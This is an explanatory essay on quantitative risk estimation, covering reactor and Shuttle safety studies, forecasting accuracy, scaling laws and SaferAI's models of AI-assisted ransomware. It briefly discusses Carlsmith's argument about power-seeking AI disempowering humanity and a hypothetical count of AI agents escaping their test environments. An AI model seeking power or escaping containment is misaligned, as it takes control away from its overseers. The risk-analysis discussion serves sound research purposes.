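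Suppose criminals have to get into a hospital's network, run a malicious program, gain administrator rights, spread to other computers and encrypt the records, and each of these five steps has a 0.5 probability of success. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at another, the attack works 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%, of the time, compared with 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together.

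The truth is probably somewhere in between. Say half of all hospitals have poor defences, where attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half have good ones, where they succeed 10% of the time. Testers who tried any one step at randomly chosen hospitals would still measure 50%. But the whole attack succeeds with probability

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 30%

With 200 attempts a year and €2 million per success, the three assumptions lead to very different losses:

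| Relation between the steps | Chance of success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1% | €12.5 million |
| Linked by the quality of the defences | 30% | €118 million |
| Always succeed or fail together | 50% | €200 million |

Multiplication is still correct for linked steps if each probability is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Attackers who have got in are probably in a badly defended hospital, so their chance of success is 82% at the second step and about 90% at each of the last three. Multiplying all five probabilities, including the initial 50%, again gives 30%. An expert who answers "50%" for every step has ignored that earlier successes make it more likely that the target is badly defended.

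Dependence between steps can also make the true figure lower than 3.1%. If a noisy break-in alerts the hospital's staff, success at the first step makes the later ones harder.

### Means and medians of a product

The product of uncertain inputs can have a mean far above its median. The Drake equation, a well-studied example, estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Many published versions give a large number, which makes it puzzling that nobody has found any sign of such a civilization.

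*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) traces the paradox to the use of single numbers for uncertain factors. Its simplified example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilization. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its middle value, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars then has 100 civilizations on average, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When each factor was instead drawn at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

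Both calculations give an average of 100 civilizations, but the median in the second is only about 9. A few very small factors are enough to make the product tiny, while a minority of cases with mostly large factors raise the mean. Using single numbers therefore gave the right mean, and the mistake was to treat that mean as a known rate.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues chose ranges that reflected their reading of the science. The resulting distribution had a mean of 27 million civilizations and a median of 0.32, with a 52% chance that the expected number is below one. These results depend heavily on the judgement that scientists' uncertainty about how often life begins on a suitable planet spans many tens of orders of magnitude. But when the researchers instead drew each factor from other scientists' published estimates, the chance of a value below one was still 30%.

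An insurer with thousands of unrelated policies needs the mean, because its total losses will be close to the sum of the means. Someone who wants to know what will probably happen needs the median. When a product is as skewed as the Drake equation, the mean and median are far apart, so any single figure will mislead one of them.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers have been making such calculations the longest. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a loss of emergency power, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that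 could cause it.

The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

Reactors depend on backups, so the risk figure depends on how often a backup fails along with the system it backs up. If two emergency generators each fail to start once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if one failure in ten has a cause that also stops the other generator, both will fail about once in 1,000 attempts. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled many safety systems at once.

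When Rasmussen's team didn't know how strongly failures were linked, it sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes. For the hospital attack, this would give √(0.031 × 0.5) = 12.5%. But there is no reason to expect the true probability to equal this mean, and in the example with good and bad defences it was 30%.

In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds were too narrow. Its reasons included thin data and poor statistical methods. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

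Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Coolant had escaped through a valve that stuck open, and the operators misread the situation. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Lewis's group had also recommended using the study's methods to set priorities, and regulators used them much more after the accident.

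By March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, and five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 2,800 reactor-years, about seven times the study's estimate and outside its error bounds. The comparison is rough, because the study analysed two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. The three Fukushima meltdowns also weren't independent, since a single tsunami flooded the backup generators.

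Nuclear risk assessment remains good at ranking weak points. If an analyst underestimates every accident sequence by a factor of five, the sequences are still ranked correctly even though the total is too low. Engineers can calculate how much the core-melt frequency would fall if a particular valve never failed, then improve the valves that contribute most to it. The ranking can be wrong if the analyst overlooks a sequence or misses a shared cause that affects some sequences more than others. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear industry, like the four others they compared, combines probabilities with fixed safety requirements, so its safety doesn't depend on the calculated total alone.

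### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

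The flight record couldn't support such a figure. The Shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch, and 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 9. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been right.

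*Challenger* also had a backup that shared a weakness with the primary part. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in the booster rockets. If each ring leaked on one launch in 100 and the leaks were independent, both would leak on one launch in 10,000. But the leaks weren't independent, because cold weather could stiffen both rings at once, as it did on the morning of the accident.

### SaferAI's six steps

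SaferAI has brought this kind of analysis to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps of an attack, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these parameters for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
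4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI system could help.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change as AI systems solve harder benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It takes the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. In one scenario, a gang of about ten people steals and encrypts a small company's data for ransom. These are its baseline values:

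| Parameter | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious programs | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding important systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other computers | 50% | 65% | 80% |
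| Collecting the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Multiplying the most likely values of the nine steps gives 6.4%, so ten gangs making 200 attempts each would carry out about 130 successful attacks a year. The baseline also includes a 30% chance that a successful attack leads to a ransom payment.

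The appendix shows where these numbers come from, which most risk estimates don't do. To estimate the number of gangs, the analysts started with a guess that 700 criminal groups and individuals use rented ransomware. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of the right size. They then multiplied by 40% for the share that both steals and encrypts data, and by 29% for the share that gets in through a software vulnerability, which gave about ten gangs.

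The number of attempts per year was estimated in three ways. An estimate of a gang's working time gave 150. Dividing the number of recorded successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10% gave 350. Dividing the number of successes a gang might need to stay motivated by the same rate gave 400. The final estimate was 200.

Two of those three figures depend on the success rate, which is also a separate factor in the model. If the true rate were 5%, the records of successful attacks would imply 700 attempts instead of 350, and the number of successes would stay the same. A simulation that varies attempts and the success rate independently can therefore produce totals that conflict with the records.

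The errors in the nine steps may also be linked. If every step is at its 5th percentile, the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, and if every step is at its 95th, it succeeds 43% of the time, almost 400 times as often. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 90% range for the product spans only a factor of about 12, by a rough calculation. That range is probably too narrow, because a mistake about how well small companies defend themselves would push most of the steps in the same direction. Lewis's group made the same criticism of reactor risk estimates.

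To check the baseline, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that the expert was paying attention, but there was only one reviewer, and a plausible error would be harder to notice than a deliberate one.

#### From benchmark to damage

The models use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities. The analysts chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For every parameter, experts imagined an AI system that could reliably solve a given task but nothing harder, and estimated the parameter's value if criminals had full access to that system. With ten parameters and five tasks for each, every expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The analysts approached 43 experts, and nine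 took part.

Each estimate consists of a best guess and a range, to which the analysts fit a curve. For probabilities they use Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of gangs they use a stretched version, called PERT, with

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If the number of gangs is between 1 and 40 and most likely 10, the mean is 13.5. The most likely value understates the mean whenever the range extends further above it than below it, and multiplying most likely values together makes the error larger.

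The analysts then combine the curves by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing values from them at random many times. Each draw takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates stay together.

The analysts used human experts to estimate the effect of AI only in the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. In the risk models, the best AI of October 2025, which newer systems have since overtaken, raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The damage was higher still for a system that could solve all the benchmark tasks.

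In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, AI seemed to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, and their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Such a range can have a lower mean even if its best guess is higher. For example, a range of 8 to 13 gangs with a most likely value of 10.5 has a mean of 10.5, below the baseline's 13.5. Part of AI's apparent benefit was therefore a side effect of how the model set its ranges.

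In the scenario that both groups estimated, human experts sometimes predicted an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The two groups' probabilities for the attack steps were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. If two quantities in a product are each 70% lower, the product is about one-eleventh as large.

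The cyber report shows each result as a mean with the range that contains the middle half of the simulated values. For the human experts, the mean was above this range, so more than three-quarters of the simulated values were below the mean. The ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much damage could vary from year to year. A company that wants to know the chance of a ruinous year needs a different calculation. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, very large losses.

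They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Comparisons between steps and scenarios are more useful, as in nuclear engineering. However, the two scenarios in which AI seemed to help defenders show that even the direction of an effect can be an artefact.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each one to those it directly affects. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. In the hospital example, "quality of defences" would have an arrow to each of the five steps. Its table would give a 50% probability of good defences, and each step's table would give 90% or 10%, depending on the defences.

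The network can also take in new evidence. If we learn that attackers have got into a hospital's systems, the probability that its defences are poor rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 30% to 59%. A model that treats the five steps as independent would give 0.5⁴, or about 6%, because four steps remain.

The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, but simplified. Experts estimate the probability of each attack step, given success at the previous step and a certain benchmark score. This is enough if attackers can complete a step only after completing all the earlier ones. Otherwise, it misses some of the dependence between steps, and in the hospital example it would give 23% instead of 30%. The models also leave out any link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although more criminals would presumably try an attack that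 works more often.

In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with a fuller network that Jackson and others had proposed for deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold. The fuller network includes defences and safeguards, so it can estimate how they change the result. But someone has to estimate the probabilities in its tables, which grow quickly. An outcome affected by ten yes-or-no quantities needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as when attacks lead to new defences and attackers then respond to those defences.

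Most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection, so several steps become easier at once. Five parameters form ten pairs that could be linked, and ten form 45. Estimating every link may add more uncertainty than it removes. A reasonable compromise is to include the one or two shared causes that matter most, such as the quality of the defences, and to report how much the result changes with their strength.

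### Missing scenarios

An attack may also have several possible routes. If three independent routes each have a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7%. An analyst who thinks of only one of the routes will report 3%.

Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term, a small probability for unlisted causes. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that their models don't include every path. They also don't sum the risk across their scenarios, because the scenarios are too narrow to cover all cyber risk between them.

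Workshop participants concluded that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can justify action, since adding the missing scenarios can only increase a risk that is already too high, but it can't show that a system is safe. The figure is a lower bound only if the analyst hasn't overestimated the risk from the scenarios in the model.

### Carlsmith's six premises

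The best-known chain of probabilities about AI comes from a 2021 report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He used six premises to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The probability he gave each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans, at an affordable cost | 65% |
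| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. In 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers who gave their own probabilities for the argument got results from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Dividing the argument into six premises thus did little to bring people to a common figure, although it let readers see which premises they disagreed about.

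One reviewer, Nate Soares, objected that long chains of steps bias the result downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 article in which Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning. Trump's win doesn't prove that forecast wrong, but the stages were clearly linked, because a candidate who survives the first few is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

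People also hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%. If an argument has five premises that each deserve 99%, but someone gives each one 90%, the product is 59% instead of 95%.

Carlsmith took the objection seriously. He had made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, which is the correct way to handle linked stages, and he favoured checking the product against other ways of dividing up the argument. A shorter argument can also hide doubtful assumptions that a longer one would state. But conditional probabilities help only if people imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, which is hard when that world differs from the present in five ways at once.

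Long lists of alternatives have the opposite bias. Suppose an analyst lists 30 independent routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 0.1%, but assigns each one 1% because they are reluctant to go lower. The calculated chance that at least one occurs is 26%, when it should be 3%.

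## Testing a metric on data it was not built from

Carlsmith's reviewers gave very different probabilities for the same catastrophe, and rearranging the premises won't show whose estimate is closest. For most metrics, people can settle such a disagreement with an out-of-sample test, which compares a metric's predictions with data that wasn't used to build it. Predictions about catastrophes are harder to test this way because the data may never become available.

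### Fit, cross-validation and forecasts

Suppose an analyst counts AI incidents at a group of hospitals each year for five years and gets 10, 14, 13, 18 and 20. A straight line through these counts misses them by 0.9 on average. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through all five points, so its in-sample fit (its match with the data used to build it) is perfect, but it predicts −10 incidents for the sixth year.

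The curve is overfitted, which means that it follows the chance ups and downs of those five years as if they were a pattern. The analyst can't detect this from in-sample fit, because extra adjustable numbers never make that fit worse. In cross-validation, the analyst leaves out one year, fits the line or curve to the other four, predicts the missing year, and repeats this for every year.

| | Average miss, in-sample | Average miss, cross-validation | Prediction for year 6 |
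|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.9 | 1.3 | 22 |
| Curve through every point | 0 | 10.7 | −10 |

Cross-validation has limits too. If the analyst tries fifty formulas and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. The left-out years also come from the same period as the rest, so the test can't show whether the formula will still work if criminals change their methods next year. A forecast published before anyone knows the outcome avoids both problems, but the analyst has to wait for the result.

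### The Brier score

Judging probabilities takes many forecasts and a scoring rule, since an 80% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed what is now the most common rule. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

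Here is an invented forecaster's record for one year:

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model scores above 90% on a certain benchmark | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Criminals shut down a hospital with an AI agent | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| A regulator fines an AI developer | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The average is 0.163. To find out whether that is good, we need a simple baseline. If 40% of similar events happened in earlier years, someone who knew nothing else could have answered 40% each time and scored (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.16) ÷ 3 = 0.227. The forecaster's skill is then

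skill = 1 − 0.163 ÷ 0.227 = 0.28

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means the forecaster matched the baseline, and a negative value means the forecaster did worse. Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone. If the regulator had imposed a fine, the same forecasts would have had a skill of 0.67.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event's real chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

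q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p equals q. But the formula also shows why the score is nearly useless for rare events. Someone who says 0.1% when the real chance is 1% loses only 0.000081 per forecast. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, punishes such mistakes more heavily, but most of the punishment comes only when the event happens. It would take roughly 300 similar questions to tell the two figures apart with any confidence, since about three of the events should then happen at 1% and probably none at 0.1%.

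### Infinite population in November 2026

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula for world population in *Science*:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so the predicted population goes to infinity. The paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster chose his own birthday as a joke and that the paper's error bound was plus or minus five and a half years.

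The three had fitted the formula to 24 population estimates covering nearly two thousand years. They assumed that people cooperate better as their numbers rise, so that the yearly percentage growth also rises, whereas under exponential growth it stays the same. They also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the data of their own time: Charlemagne within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

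The formula had a good reputation for decades. Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern calls the predictions remarkably accurate until around 1993.

A simple baseline casts doubt on that praise. World population grew by 18.9% in the 1950s, according to figures in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*. Suppose someone in 1960 had predicted the same percentage growth in every later decade. The table compares the two predictions with the actual population, in billions. The actual figure for 1975 comes from Live Science's *How many people are in the world?* and the others from Infoplease.

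| Year | Doomsday formula | 1950s growth continues | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 8.6 | 7.8 |

The baseline is closer in every row. The comparison is a little unfair to the formula, because the baseline starts from the actual 1960 population, while the formula had to fit two millennia of data and was already 8% too low that year. If we scale the formula up to match 1960, it does about as well as the baseline until 1990 and much worse afterwards. Its thirty years of good predictions were therefore no evidence for its distinctive claim that growth keeps speeding up, because ordinary growth predicted nearly the same numbers.

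The formula looked most accurate in the early 1990s because its population total, after decades of being too low, was overtaking the real one. Comparing growth instead of totals would have revealed the problem earlier, since the formula's population grew by 27% in the 1980s and the real one by 19%. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the real growth rate peaked at just over 2% a year in 1963 and was below 1% by 2020. The formula gives a rate of about 14% for 2020.

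The original data fit more than one doomsday date. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the formula and notes that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well. Scaled to the population of 1960, that version gives 5.9 billion people for 2020 instead of the original formula's 27 billion.

*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) defends von Foerster's paper as tongue-in-cheek. Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster, who wanted to show that past data can't predict a system that regulates itself, and to persuade people to limit population growth before nature did. Von Foerster's paper did say only what would happen *if* growth continued as before. But it gave no reason to expect that growth would continue that way, and it didn't, because people chose to have fewer children.

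Demographers at the United Nations do better by making separate assumptions about births and deaths. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compared UN projections since 1968 with later estimates of world population up to 2020. Most were within 1 to 2%, and none was off by more than 5%, partly because errors in different regions cancelled out. Long-range projections are less stable. In 2019 the UN expected the population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing, but in 2022 it expected a peak of 10.4 billion in the 2080s.

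### Scaling laws

AI developers also fit curves to their data. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Its loss measures how bad those predictions are on average, and is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the text that actually comes next. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of the computing used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%.

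In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed law to several hundred training runs:

loss = E + A ÷ size^α + B ÷ data^β

Size is the number of adjustable values in the network, data is the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training, and E is a floor that no amount of either can lower. The researchers concluded that developers were building models too large for the text they trained them on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much computing as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the size and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark, which was good out-of-sample evidence for the conclusion.

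The printed equation was nevertheless wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a graph in the paper and found that the equation fitted them badly. They also noticed that confidence intervals as narrow as the paper's would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. The DeepMind team traced the error to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

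| | E | A | α | B | β | Predicted loss for Chinchilla | Best size for that computing | Best amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 33 billion | 3.0 trillion tokens |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 1.97 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion tokens |

The last three columns follow from the constants. The two versions give almost the same loss for Chinchilla, but their best sizes differ by a factor of more than two, partly because the original paper rounded its exponents. Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable values and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens because two other methods in the DeepMind paper gave roughly that split. As with the gravity equation of trade, a formula can predict one quantity well and still lead to bad decisions.

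OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, shortly after training began. It based the prediction on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate.

#### From loss to ability

People who assess risk care about what a model can do, and loss is only indirectly related to that. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate per step rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. A smooth improvement in prediction can therefore produce a sudden gain in ability, and the size of the gain depends on details of the task that the loss doesn't capture.

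Recent attempts to predict benchmark scores have had mixed results. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used small models to predict the accuracy of two much larger ones. Their predictions came within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined published results and found that scores followed a predictable trend on only 39% of tasks. Small changes to an experiment, such as which text the researchers used to measure loss, could change the trend completely.

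In December 2025, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported better results when they predicted accuracy directly from the training budget, without using the loss. A simple power law worked on several popular benchmarks for models with up to 17 billion parameters. Those benchmarks test ordinary abilities, so it is unknown whether the method would work for, say, the ability to plan a cyberattack.

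Loss in this first stage of training has also become a less complete guide. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names three other sources of recent progress: reinforcement learning, more computing power used while a model answers, and better software that lets the model work as an agent. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A forecast based only on the first stage of training would have left out much of what drives such gains.

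### The record of AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) predicted risks to humanity. The institute also asked about events in the next few years so that it could score some of the answers.

By 2025, the institute could compare those answers with events. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. On four AI questions, including this one, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Across all the questions scored so far, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

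Todd's review in October 2026 found the same error in newer forecasts, including his own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
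| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Most forecasters also underestimated how long a task AI agents can complete. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. AI has solved one, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A single miss proves little, since events with a 7% chance should happen 7% of the time. Many misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but weaker than the same number of independent misses, because faster AI progress would have caused all of them.

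Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extrapolated percentages in a straight line, so that a rise from 2% to 4% would correspond to a later rise from 10% to 12%. On a steady exponential trend, the later rise would be from 10% to 20%. The exponential pattern has to fail near 100%, because a score cannot go higher than that.

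Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and his median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen.

This record does not settle whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how high they put the long-term risks. Experts did better on AI benchmarks, which is some reason to trust them more about how fast AI will improve, but the record has no questions on whether a very capable AI would kill everyone.

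### Zero events in n trials

If a harm has a chance p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The figure of about 1 in 9 for the Space Shuttle after 24 safe flights came from the exact formula.

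If a developer runs 3,000 tests of an AI agent and sees no dangerous action, the rate of dangerous actions could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, customers who use the agent a million times a day would see 1,000 dangerous actions a day. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure, under conditions like those of real use.

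History supplies far fewer trials. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years without a global AI catastrophe are compatible with a risk as high as 53% a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but their reasons come from knowledge of what the systems can do rather than from those four years. Even this weak bound assumes a constant risk, although the systems of 2026 can do much more than those of 2022. The bound has a further problem for extinction, because anyone able to look back will always see a history without one.

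### Validation without outcomes

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, but the model is meant to prevent those outcomes. The experts at their workshop didn't resolve this dilemma, though they discussed several partial substitutes.

**Precursor events** are near misses and smaller failures that could have become disasters. Suppose that in 10,000 years of combined operation, 20 AI agents escape their test environments, and that each escape has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. The estimated rate is then 20 × 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one catastrophe per 50,000 agent-years. Counting the escapes is much better than guessing their number, but the 1% must still come from another source. The count will also be too low if companies hide near misses or fail to notice them, and Jackson and colleagues find that such events are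 poorly documented.

**Tests of components** check one part of a model against an experiment. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices access to an AI system, then compare how well novices with and without access do on a task such as a hacking exercise. If a risk model's estimate is that AI doubles novices' chance of success, the study's results can contradict it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the model's estimate before adding them to the model, which keeps the test out-of-sample. Even if every component passes, the combined figure can be wrong when the steps are linked, as in the example of the hospital with good or bad defences.

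**Backtests** run a model on past conditions and compare its results with what happened. They take few resources to run, and a model that can't reproduce last year's ransomware losses probably shouldn't be trusted to predict next year's. But estimates of the damage from an attack often differ between sources, and vulnerability databases usually don't record whether AI played a part. Analysts also know the past when they build the model, so they can easily end up testing it on the same data they fitted it to. Von Foerster's calculation about Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon was a backtest, and its steadily shrinking errors made the doomsday date look more reliable than it was.

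**Stability checks** don't require outcome data. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies one input over its plausible range and sees how much the result changes. If the risk figure hardly moves, an error in that input matters little. The workshop also discussed Shapley values, a way to divide a result among its inputs. Suppose the number of attacks doubles from 100 to 200 and the success rate doubles from 5% to 10%, so successful attacks rise from 5 to 20. If the analyst changes the number of attacks first, that change accounts for 5 of the 15 extra successes. If the analyst changes the success rate first, the change in the number of attacks accounts for 10. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders, which gives 7.5 for each.

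If the ranking of inputs by Shapley value stays the same when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least coherent, but it may still be wrong. A program that outputs "5%" whatever the inputs passes every stability check, so passing these checks can't confirm that a model is robust, though failing them can show that it is fragile.

Workshop participants also favoured several models with different assumptions over a single best one. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most, which is enough for someone choosing a safeguard. This agreement is weaker evidence if the assumptions in both models came from the same few papers.

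These substitutes work best for risks such as cyberattacks, which are made up of familiar parts. Loss of control over a future AI system has few precursors to count and no agreed list of components to test.

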